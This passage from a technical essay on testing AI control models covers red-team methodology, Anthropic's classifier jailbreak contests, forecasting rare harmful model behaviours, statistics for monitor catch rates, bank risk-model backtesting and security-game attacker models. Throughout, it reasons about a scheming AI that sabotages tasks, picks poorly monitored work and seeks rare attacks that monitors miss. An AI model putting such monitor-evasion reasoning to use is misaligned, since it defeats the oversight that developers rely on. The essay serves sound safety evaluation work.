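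A scheming AI would not get 10,000 attempts at sabotage if the first caught attempt ends its access, but it might spend a long time planning a single attempt. The red team should therefore log its attempts and the hours it spends on them, and the developer should state how many attempts and hours it thinks a real attacker could have.

Plotting discoveries against effort gives some idea of what remains to be found. Suppose one red team has found 8, 12, 14 and 15 kinds of successful attack after 50, 100, 150 and 200 hours, while another has found 8, 15, 23 and 30. Only the first search is levelling off. Under an estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of successes. If each team had 60 successes, and the first had seen three kinds exactly once and the second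 18, the chances would be roughly 5% and 30%.

When a red team's results level off, it shows only that this particular team is running out of ideas. A second team with different skills may make further progress, which is one reason to hire one.

The number of failures a red team finds also doesn't show how often failures occur, because red teamers concentrate on whatever works. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated red teaming can show where a model fails without giving the probability of the failure. The researchers instead define a distribution of prompts first, then estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose they keep the most severe 10% of a random sample, generate new prompts that are at least as severe, and again keep the top 10%. If 30% of the next sample reaches the target severity,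 the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. They tested this on excessively long and repetitive replies, and caution that the result depends on the chosen distribution and does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

A control model also needs a defined population of attacks. If the predicted catch rate for typical attempts is 64.8%, the red team shouldn't submit only the best results of a month's search. Typical attempts are the wrong sample under an attacker model in which the AI waits for its best opportunity.

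A weak red team makes an upper bound easy to meet, and it can also make a wrong point prediction look right. Suppose the safeguards would catch only 45% of a capable attacker's attempts, but they catch 65% of attempts by a mediocre red team. That result almost matches the prediction of 64.8%. One check is to have the new team attack the previous monitor as well. In the earlier example, the safeguards caught 50% of the old team's attempts under that monitor. If they catch 70% of the new team's, the new team is probably weaker.

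### A safeguard that passed one test and failed another

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests of AI classifiers that guard against misuse by blocking requests for dangerous information. Members of the public attacked the classifiers, and Anthropic looked for a universal success, one approach that got detailed answers to every forbidden question.

| | First test | Later test |
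|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in one week |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Outcome | No universal success | Four participants got all eight answers, one of them with a clearly universal approach |

The first test used a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the second used a revised version, so the results are not directly comparable. Before the second test, Anthropic had judged the revised version about as robust as the prototype based on automated tests, in which 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. That average poorly predicted what a few persistent people could do.

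If universal successes occur at a constant rate, finding none in 3,000 hours, as the first test did, shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. The later test found one in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 44% of the time, so the first result would be unsurprising even if the two versions were equally robust.

The rate wasn't constant either. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, and then four participants did so in the last two. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would be about 0.7%. Participants presumably improved with practice, so a lack of early successes can simply mean that the attackers are still learning. More participants may also have joined, or they may have worked harder, as the week went on.

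The first result also depended on the choice of outcome. The software developer Simon Willison objected that success against only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. His objection is stronger for sabotage, since an AI might need only one kind of attack to work. A control test should count every uncaught attempt and record its severity separately.

### Knowledge, pay and stopping rules

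An AI agent inside a company may be able to read the monitor's code, its instructions or the guidance for reviewers. If the red team knows less than the agent could find out, it will be at a disadvantage and the measured catch rate will be too high. The developer should therefore tell the red team everything about the safeguards that the agent could find out. This conflicts with freshness if the agent could also read old red-team reports. One solution is to run two teams, one with the reports and one without, and publish both catch rates. The team without the reports tests the model on new attacks, while the other team shows how much the reports help an attacker.

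Feedback during the test also gives attackers knowledge. In Anthropic's later test, an automated grader checked whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic notes that this made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have responded to suspicious users. Both choices suit a test meant to find weaknesses, but a test of a predicted catch rate should give attackers the feedback they are assumed to get in the control model.

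How red teamers are paid affects which attacks a developer sees. Paying per attempt rewards quick, clumsy attacks, which raise the catch rate. Paying only for successes encourages attackers to repeat whatever worked last time. On the third day of its later test, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universial approach. Once someone wins a prize for the first success, everyone else has little reason to continue, so the number of successes may understate how many were possible. Anthropic paid all four participants, $55,000 in total, but they could not have counted on that during the test. For a control test, an hourly wage plus a bonus for each new kind of success would distort the results less.

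Stopping rules can bias the catch rate in either direction. If the true catch rate is 64.8% and the red team stops at its first uncaught attempt, the measured rate will average only about 43% over many tests, because every test ends with a miss and many are very short. A developer who can stop when the figures look good will tend to overstate the catch rate. If the true rate is 58%, the measured rate will be at least 64.8% about 9% of the time after 100 attempts, but only about 3% of the time after 200. Anthropic's test would have recorded zero successes instead of four if it had closed after five days. The registration should fix the number of attempts or the closing date.

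### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

No red team can make as many attempts as a large deployment allows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting the worst case in a large set of queries from a much smaller set.

They extrapolate the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces it once in 10,000 answers will usually look harmless in a test with one answer per query, but its elicitation probability still shows how close it is to causing trouble. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

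ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p*. They then assume that among the riskiest queries, the share *S* that scores above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. Their forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives the riskiest query in 100 a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore foresee a serious failure even though no query in the sample came close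 to one.

In the main experiment, an AI model wrote up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics. For four Anthropic models, the researchers fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general.

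The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Some forecasts missed by far more than the average. If 72% of the errors were at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged at least 3.4, a factor of more than 2,000, to produce an overall average of 1.7.

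A second experiment is more relevant to control models. Jones and colleagues gave a model different standing instructions and measured how often it chose the misaligned answer, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the sample made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller where a developer would most need a forecast.

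They also used the method to plan red-teaming, by predicting whether a fixed budget would be better spent on many queries from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the predictions were correct 79% of the time.

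Of the six holdouts, this design applied almost none, because the sample and the larger set came from the same AI model with the same instructions. Only the number of queries changed. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study a shift between test and deployment, or attackers who adapt to the model. They add that fitting ten points makes the forecast sensitive to the particular sample, and that the sample may be too small to show how the most extreme cases behave.

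### How the forecasts fared later

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. With samples of 44 prompts, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate the error to expect from a larger sample, because they are for the deployment size that was worst for each model and the samples were smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used. The bias also depends on the behaviour, since the forecasts for four of five other scores, including the length of replies, were too high on average.

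Forecasts can be too low because the sample happens to lack a rare kind of input. In the password game, 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks. A random sample of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Even a carefully fitted line through the ordinary prompts gives little information about the strong ones. Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the AI until the forecasts fitted, which reduced the squared error about 60-fold in this game. When they first tried this on the real prompts, the retrained models stopped giving usable replies. A gentler version avoided this but reduced the error only about threefold.

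Angell and colleagues addressed the reliance on a single fixed sentence. They altered each model to give harmful answers more readily, sampled answers from the altered version, and reweighted the results to estimate how likely the original model was to give a harmful answer. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

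They then used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the collection at random, and it had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so nearly every request must have had versions in both parts. The test shows that the method can extrapolate to new wordings of familiar requests. A stricter test would have held out whole requests.

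A developer could apply the same method to a monitor by having it read each attack many times and recording how often it misses the attack. A line fitted to the results from 200 attacks would predict the monitor's miss rate on the most evasive attack among 20,000. That prediction would hold only if the 20,000 came from the same distribution as the 200, and a scheming AI would have a strong reason to search for rare kinds of attack that the 200 did not include.

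## Comparing predicted and realised catch rates

Suppose a fresh red team makes 100 attempts, placed at random across the agents' work, and the safeguards catch 50 of them. The control model predicted a catch rate of 64.8%, so the realised rate is 14.8 percentage points below the prediction. The developer has to know how often chance alone would produce a gap that large before concluding that the model is wrong.

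If the true catch rate were 64.8% and the attempts were independent, the standard error of the realised rate would be

√(0.648 × 0.352 / 100) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The gap is about 3.1 standard errors, and chance would produce a result this low in only about 0.2% of tests. The exact binomial interval gives the same verdict. It contains every true rate that 50 catches in 100 would not contradict at the 95% level, and it runs from about 40% to 60%.

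This comparison treats the 64.8% as exact, although the developer fitted it to an exercise of only 200 attempts. Allowing for chance in that exercise as well raises the standard error to 5.6 points and reduces the gap to 2.7 standard errors, which still suggests that the model is wrong.

### Ten attackers with ten attempts each

That verdict depends on the attempts being independent, but red teamers tend to repeat their own methods. Suppose ten attackers each made ten attempts, and the outcomes of any two attempts by the same attacker have a correlation of 0.3. With an average catch rate of 50%, the safeguards have a 65% chance of catching an attempt if they caught another by the same attacker, and a 35% chance if they missed it. An attacker's tenth attempt therefore adds less information about the safeguards than an independent attempt would, because the other nine already provide much of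 it.

The design effect is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the catch rate. For *m* attempts per attacker and a correlation of *ρ*, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

Dividing 100 by 3.7 gives an effective sample of about 27 independent attempts. The standard error grows to 9.2 points and the gap falls to 1.6 standard errors, which is no longer a clear refutation. The same 50 catches would mean more or less depending on how many people the developer had hired:

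| Attackers × attempts each | Design effect | Effective sample | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 50 × 2 | 1.3 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 20 × 5 | 2.2 | 45 | 2.1 |
| 10 × 10 | 3.7 | 27 | 1.6 |
| 1 × 100 | 30.7 | 3 | 0.6 |

Extra attempts by the same ten people soon stop helping, because the effective sample can't exceed 10/0.3, or about 33, no matter how many they make. The bottom row matters for red teams made of AI models, since a hundred attacks from one model with one set of instructions may count as only one attacker.

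Nobody knows in advance how strongly the outcomes of one attacker's attempts are correlated, and ten attackers give only a rough estimate. The developer can avoid estimating this correlation by treating each attacker's catch rate as one observation. Suppose ten attackers make ten attempts each, and the safeguards catch 9, 9, 8, 6, 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of them. The average catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 72%. The interval includes the predicted 64.8%, so the test doesn't refute the model, but it also includes 30%, so the developer can't claim that the test supported it.

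### How many attempts a test needs

The developer should work out before the test how large a shortfall it could detect. Suppose the prediction is 65%, the developer wants to notice if the true rate is only 55%, and it accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a correct prediction. To notice the shortfall 80% of the time, it needs roughly

[(1.645 × √(0.65 × 0.35) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.10]² ≈ 145

attempts, or about 150 once it allows for catches being whole numbers. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Telling 65% from 60% takes about four times as many.

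If each attacker makes ten attempts, and attempts by the same attacker have a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs about 555 attempts from 56 attackers to reliably detect a drop in the catch rate to 55%. That is equivalent to about 150 independent attempts. The test with ten attackers would have detected such a drop only about 30% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference from the prediction" would be very weak evidence that the prediction was right.

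### Matching the false-alarm rate

A monitor typically gives each transcript a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so predicted and realised catch rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate.

The example prediction assumed that the monitor flags 1% of harmless transcripts. Suppose the fresh test used a lower threshold, which flags 3% of them. The figures below assume that the scores of harmless transcripts and attacks form bell curves of equal width.

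| False-alarm rate | Old attacks flagged | New attacks flagged | Catch rate on new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 65% | 52.7% |
| 3% | 90% | 80% | 64.8% |

At the false-alarm rate in the prediction, the monitor's flag rate is 15 percentage points lower for the new attacks than for the old ones. The test would still report a catch rate of exactly 64.8%, which the developer would see as a success. The lower threshold also sends reviewers 2,700 false alarms a week instead of 900, so their confirmation rate may fall below 90%.

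Freezing the threshold, as the registration requires, prevents deliberate changes, but the false-alarm rate can still drift when the agents' work changes. The developer should save the monitor's scores as well as its flags, so that it can find the threshold that 1% of the test period's harmless transcripts exceed and count the attacks above it. With 90,000 harmless transcripts a week, this matches the false-alarm rate very precisely. Adjusting for the reviewers' workload is harder, because nobody can rerun the test period to see how they would have done with a third of the work. It makes sense to publish both the catch rate at the matched threshold and the catch rate at the frozen threshold, which is what the safeguards achieved.

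### What counts as an attack

The catch rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. A stand-in AI instructed to sabotage a task may misunderstand the instructions, give up halfway, or do something harmless that the red team's log still records as an attempt. If the monitor correctly does not flag the harmless action, it is scored as a miss and lowers the catch rate.

If the developer reviews the 50 uncaught attempts and decides that 20 of them were not attacks, the catch rate rises to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and no longer refutes the prediction. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but the developer reviewed only the misses. If the same standard would also have removed 10 of the caught attempts, the proper figure is 40 out of 70, or 57%.

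Two people who don't know what the monitor did should independently label every attempt, using a definition from the registration. The developer should publish how often they disagreed. If including or excluding the disputed cases changes the verdict, the test is inconclusive.

Errors in the harmless sample matter less for the catch rate, but they can distort the threshold. If the monitor flags a transcript in which an agent did misbehave, counting that flag as a false alarm would make the monitor look worse than it is.

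### Averages that hide errors

Suppose a larger test has 100 attempts on software work and 100 on research work, and the safeguards catch 84 of the software attempts and 46 of the research attempts. The overall catch rate is 65%, almost exactly as predicted, but the prediction is about 19 points too low for software and 19 points too high for research. Each of these gaps is about four standard errors.

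The average catch rate would change if the mix of tasks changed. If research made up 80% of the attempts, the catch rate would be 0.2 × 84% + 0.8 × 46%, or about 54%. An attacker that can choose its tasks would do all its sabotage in research and face a catch rate of 46%. Deterring an AI that loses as much from being caught as it gains from success takes a catch rate above 50%, so a developer relying on the average might expect this AI to behave when the lower catch rate in research would not deter it.

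When results are split into many small groups, some groups are likely to show low catch rates by chance. For example, with ten task types, 20 attempts on each and a true catch rate of 65% for every type, the lowest measured rate would average about 48%. The developer should therefore retest the type that looks weakest with new attempts before concluding that it is a weak spot.

### Scoring graded predictions

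A control model can give each attempt its own probability of being caught, depending on the task, the attacker or the tools involved. The developer then needs a score for the whole set of predictions. One option is the logarithmic score from the registration, and another is the Brier score, which is the average squared error:

(1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the predicted probability that the safeguards catch attempt *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if they catch it and 0 if they don't. Like the logarithmic score, it rewards honest forecasts, and lower is better.

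The original model predicted a 64.8% chance of catching each of the software and research attempts discussed earlier. Suppose a rival model's registered predictions were 80% for software and 50% for research.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 64.8% for every attempt | 0.228 | 0.647 |
| 80% for software, 50% for research | 0.193 | 0.569 |

The rival scores better on both, although its average prediction, 65%, is almost the same. Comparing only overall catch rates would have shown practically no difference between the two.

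The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecast is nearly certain. If an attempt gets through after a model gave the safeguards a 99% chance of catching it, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9. Suppose 1% of attempts actually get through and a model predicts 0.1%. Its average Brier score is less than 1% worse than an accurate model's, but its logarithmic score is 25% worse. The logarithmic score is therefore better at detecting overconfidence about rare misses, which is the most serious error a control model can make. However, a single miss after a prediction of 100% makes the logarithmic score infinite, so one mislabelled attempt can ruin a good model's score. The developer could forbid predictions of exactly 0% or 100% and report both scores.

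### How regulators test banks' risk models

Bank regulators have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. Large banks use their own models to estimate value-at-risk, a loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The estimate helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Backtesting compares the estimates with the bank's actual losses, and a day when the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception. A bank that understates its risk can hold less capital, just as a developer that overstates its catch rate can deploy with fewer safeguards.

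Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test of the number of exceptions. As Campbell (2005) explains in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, it compares the predicted rate of exceptions *α* with the realised rate *a* = *I*/*T*, for *I* exceptions in *T* days:

2[(*T* − *I*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *α*)) + *I* log(*a*/*α*)].

The result is zero if the rates match, and the model is rejected at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.84. For a 1% prediction over 250 days, four exceptions give 0.76, which an accurate model would reach or exceed about 38% of the time. Ten exceptions give 12.95. In the control example, uncaught attempts count as exceptions, so *α* is the predicted miss rate, 35.2%. Fifty misses in 100 attempts give 9.2, well above the threshold. Dividing by the design effect of 3.7 reduces this to 2.5, and the model is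 no longer rejected.

The bank test has little power because exceptions are rare. According to Campbell, Kupiec found that one year of data gives only a 65% chance of detecting a bank whose limit fails on 3% of days instead of 1%. Two years of data raise the chance to about 90%. (Campbell gives the one-year cut-off as eight exceptions, but the 65% fits a cut-off of seven. A cut-off of eight would give about 50%.) A control model that predicts a 35% miss rate is easier to test than one that predicts 1%, because every test will contain plenty of misses.

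Counting exceptions also ignores when they happen. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) set out a framework that tests their timing as well as their frequency. The test of clustering compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on the day after a day without one. If the model is accurate, both are 1%. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) explains that regulators care about clustering because large losses in quick succession are more likely to bankrupt a bank. It cites evidence from six large American banks that had fewer exceptions than expected, so a test of frequency alone would have found them too cautious. But the exceptions were large and appeared to come in clusters.

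With a red team, the developer can use the test to check whether a miss is more likely after another miss. Ten attackers who make ten attempts each give 90 pairs of consecutive attempts. Suppose the safeguards miss 30 of the 45 attempts that follow a miss, but only 15 of the 45 that follow a catch. The test statistic is 10.2, which is above the same threshold of 3.84, so the attempts are clearly not independent. This could reflect differences in skill between attackers. To look for tired reviewers or a monitor that was down for a day, the developer would sort all the attempts by time and run the test again.

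Campbell cautions that such a test detects only the pattern it was designed to detect. If misses tend to recur a week apart because the reviewers are short-staffed every Monday, comparing neighbouring attempts could fail to reveal the pattern. Christoffersen and Pelletier's alternative uses the time between exceptions, which detects more kinds of clustering. In one setting that Campbell describes, it identified a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the test of consecutive days.

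### The Basel zones

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, needed a rule linking exceptions to consequences, but a single cut-off did not work. According to its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, regulators who rejected every model with five or more exceptions in 250 days would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of those whose limit fails on 3% of days. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept 77.9% of the faulty ones.

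The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) therefore has three zones. The multiplier in the table scales a bank's capital requirement. The newer figures come from the Committee's *Internal models approach* (version effective from 2023), which calls the middle zone amber.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
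| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4–3.85 | 1.7–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 2 |

The yellow zone begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and the red zone begins where that chance reaches 99.99%. Penalties in the yellow zone are based on how much larger the limit would have to be to fail on only 1% of days. With five exceptions in 250 days, the estimated failure rate is 2%. If losses follow a bell curve, a limit that fails on 1% of days is about 1.14 times as large as one that fails on 2%, so the multiplier rises from 3 to roughly 3.4 (3 × 1.14).

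In the yellow zone, the Basel Committee presumes that the multiplier should rise unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for instance with separate results for parts of its business. In the red zone, the increase is automatic in all but one case. If a sudden shift in the markets causes many exceptions within a few days, all for the same reason, the regulator may instead just require the bank to update its model quickly. The Committee allows this only in the most extraordinary circumstances, presumably because any bank in the red zone would have a motive to claim it.

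### A three-zone rule for control models

A developer could register a similar rule for its test of 200 attempts. The boundaries below use the Basel percentages and allow for random variation in both the original exercise and the test. "Keep" also requires the model to beat the 50% baseline, which takes at least 116 catches. The last four columns show the probability of each decision at different true catch rates.

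| Catches in 200 | Decision | 64.8% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 or more | Keep | 98% | 22% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 97–115 | Revise | 2% | 75% | 68% | 18% |
| 96 or fewer | Withdraw | under 0.1% | 3% | 31% | 82% |

If the model is kept, the developer continues to use its predictions in deployment decisions, though a count above the registered maximum of 147 should first prompt a check for a weak red team. If the result falls in the revision zone, the developer would refit the model and test it on another fresh red team. In the meantime, the developer would plan with the lower end of the test's own interval, which for 105 catches is a catch rate of about 45%. Using this lower rate serves the same purpose as the bank's higher multiplier. If the model is withdrawn, it no longer counts as evidence for deployment, and the developer relies on precautions that don't depend on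 it, such as human approval of every risky action.

These boundaries assume independent attempts. If 20 attackers made ten attempts each, with the same correlation of 0.3, withdrawal would require 76 or fewer catches instead of 96 or fewer, so a realised catch rate of 40% would not trigger it. With 100 attackers making two attempts each, the threshold would be 93. Hiring fewer attackers therefore makes the rule more lenient, so the registration should set a minimum number.

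Several details of the bank rules are worth copying. Under the current Basel Committee rules, a day with no usable measurement counts as an exception. An attempt whose record goes missing should likewise count as uncaught, or lost logs will raise the catch rate. Banks must also document and explain every exception. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level loses the right to use the bank's model, however well the bank does overall. A developer with 50 attempts in each of four task types could similarly withdraw the model for any type with fewer than 25 catches. An accurate model would fail this test in a given type about 1% of the time, and the research work in the earlier example would probably fail it.

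The comparison with banks is weaker in two ways. A bank gets another 250 observations every year at no cost, while a developer has to pay for each attempt. A bank can also find every large loss in its own accounts, but a developer has no such record of attempts that go uncaught outside a test.

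## What field tests of security-game models found

An attacker may well study the guards before choosing a target, whereas market movements are not planned around a bank's risk model. In a security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a randomised patrol or inspection schedule. The attacker then picks a target, knowing the probabilities but not where the guards will be that day. These games are the closest precedent for a control model with an explicit attacker model, because researchers fitted them to experiments with people and later tested related models on real poachers.

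### How the attacker chooses

Let *xₜ* be the chance that a guard is at target *t*. The attacker gets a reward *Rₜ* if the target is unguarded and a penalty *Pₜ*, which is a negative number, if it is guarded. The expected payoff from attacking is

*Uₜ* = *xₜPₜ* + (1 − *xₜ*)*Rₜ*.

A perfectly rational attacker always picks the target with the highest *Uₜ*. (If there is only one target and the attacker can stay at home, this gives the earlier threshold *g*/(*g* + *L*), with *g* = *R* and *L* = −*P*.)

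Under quantal response, the attacker makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of attacking target *t* is proportional to the exponential of its payoff:

*qₜ* = exp(*λUₜ*) / Σₛ exp(*λUₛ*).

With *λ* = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* grows the choice approaches that of the rational attacker.

Subjective-utility quantal response, or SUQR, keeps this formula with *λ* = 1 but replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum:

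*Ûₜ* = *w*₁*xₜ* + *w*₂*Rₜ* + *w*₃*Pₜ*.

This attacker counts guards against a target and a large prize in its favour, each by a fixed amount, and never multiplies a probability by a payoff.

Suppose one guard spends 65% of the time at target A and 35% at target B. The attacker's reward is 10 at A and 4 at B, and the penalty is −1 at both. The expected payoffs are 2.85 at A and 2.25 at B, so the rational attacker picks A. The other two rows of the table use values researchers estimated from experiments, with *λ* = 0.76 for quantal response and weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 for SUQR.

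| Attacker model | Attacks on A | Attacks on B | Attacks that meet the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Quantal response | 61% | 39% | 53% |
| SUQR | 32% | 68% | 45% |

The guard's schedule is the same in every row, so the 20-point difference in the last column comes entirely from the attacker model. Measuring how well the guard performs at each target would not show which row is right.

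### Experiments with volunteers

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) compared these models using an online game based on Los Angeles International Airport, with eight terminals to attack and three guards. The players, mostly paid online workers, saw the rewards, the penalties and the chance of meeting a guard at each terminal. In total, 547 people played 11,102 games.

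The researchers estimated the three SUQR weights from 33 people who played ten games. They then tested the models on 100 other sets of payoffs from an earlier study. For each set, they checked whether the predicted distribution of attacks was statistically compatible with the players' choices. A perfectly accurate model would pass this test about 95% of the time. SUQR passed 51% of the time, a version of SUQR with five weights passed 44%, and quantal response passed 8%.

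The researchers also tested whether the better predictions led to better patrols. They compared SUQR with MATCH, a method that has no model of human behaviour and limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker departs from the rational choice. The SUQR schedule was significantly better for 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse for one. When the researchers gave MATCH the SUQR utility function and tuned its main setting, those counts changed to five and three. They had picked payoffs for which the methods produced dissimilar schedules, so the results don't show how often the choice of method would matter in general.

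A further experiment used 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit as attackers. The SUQR schedule still beat one designed for perfectly rational attackers in all 22 cases, 19 of them significantly, but its lead over MATCH fell to six significant wins and three losses. Another experiment used a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards. SUQR had eight wins and three losses with the old weights, and eleven wins and one loss with weights re-estimated for that game.

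The ranking of the models therefore carried over better than their weights did. The weight on guards went from −9.85 for the online workers to −11.0 for the experts and −15.29 in the larger game. The experts also put more weight on rewards. Using their weights in the two-target example raises the share of attacks on A from 32% to 49%. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019), which reused the data, points to influences that the models leave out, such as where a target appears on the screen and what players learn as they play.

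Learning matters more when the same people attack repeatedly. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had online workers play poachers in a park divided into 25 cells. Each player placed a snare in one cell, while nine rangers each guarded one cell. The same people played five rounds over a couple of weeks. After each round, the researchers refitted the attacker model and issued a new patrol schedule. They recruited new players for each model and each distribution of animals, and an average of 38 per group finished all five rounds.

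Plain SUQR broke down at the start. In the first round, the fitted weight on guards was positive for both of the distributions the researchers report (2.88 and 1.44), as if rangers attracted poachers. In fact, the players were avoiding heavily guarded cells and choosing those with low to moderate protection. Kar and colleagues repaired the model by letting perceived probabilities differ from real ones:

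*f*(*p*) = *δp^γ* / (*δp^γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*).

The fitted curves were S-shaped, which means the players treated low and medium probabilities as lower than they were and high ones as higher. With these curves in the model, the weight on guards became negative again.

The players also adapted. After a successful attack, 75% of players attacked a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% after a failed attack. The researchers included this behavior in a new model called SHARP, which also relies less on data from early rounds, when players have seen only a narrow range of guard probabilities. More players would not have widened that range. A control exercise has the same weakness if every attack faces the same monitor, because the results cannot show how attackers would respond to a different one.

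SHARP gave the defender the best results in every round after the first. The researchers judged the models by the defender's payoff rather than by the accuracy of their predictions. The most useful comparison is with a schedule that makes the defender's worst case as good as possible and so needs no attacker model. In the second round, every fitted model except SHARP did significantly worse than this worst-case schedule. With one distribution of animals, the defender lost 5.26 points per attack using the repaired SUQR model, compared with 0.18 using the worst-case schedule and 0.10 using SHARP. At best, SUQR needed all five rounds to make up its early losses.

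### From players to poachers

Rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda have recorded snares, carcasses and other signs of illegal activity for many years. Nguyen et al. (2016) used such records to build CAPTURE, a more complex relative of SUQR that accounts for terrain and the chance that rangers miss a snare. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) tested CAPTURE on data from years not used to fit it and compared it with a set of five decision trees, which classify each square kilometre by a series of simple rules.

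The decision trees performed better overall than CAPTURE. For 2015, 63% of the cells they classified as targets had recorded attacks, compared with 13% for CAPTURE, which sometimes predicted near-certain attacks across most of the park. CAPTURE found more of the attacked cells, 63% compared with 41%. Kar and colleagues suggest that there was too little good data for a model as complex as CAPTURE. The scores probably overstate how well the decision trees performed, because Kar and colleagues compared 193 variants of 41 models on the same two test years and removed about 10% of the test data for contradicting the training data.

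Because of this result, the researchers field-tested the classifiers rather than the attacker models that had performed best in the laboratory. Success in the parks is therefore little evidence for or against quantal response or SUQR.

In the first field test, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of about nine square kilometres each. The decision trees had marked both areas as likely targets, and patrols had rarely visited them before. The rangers made 25 finds, including a poached elephant and a cache of ten antelope snares, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month for the area. But 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing. The test also had no control group, so more patrolling in a neglected area might have led to more finds whatever the model had predicted.

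### The controlled tests in Uganda and Cambodia

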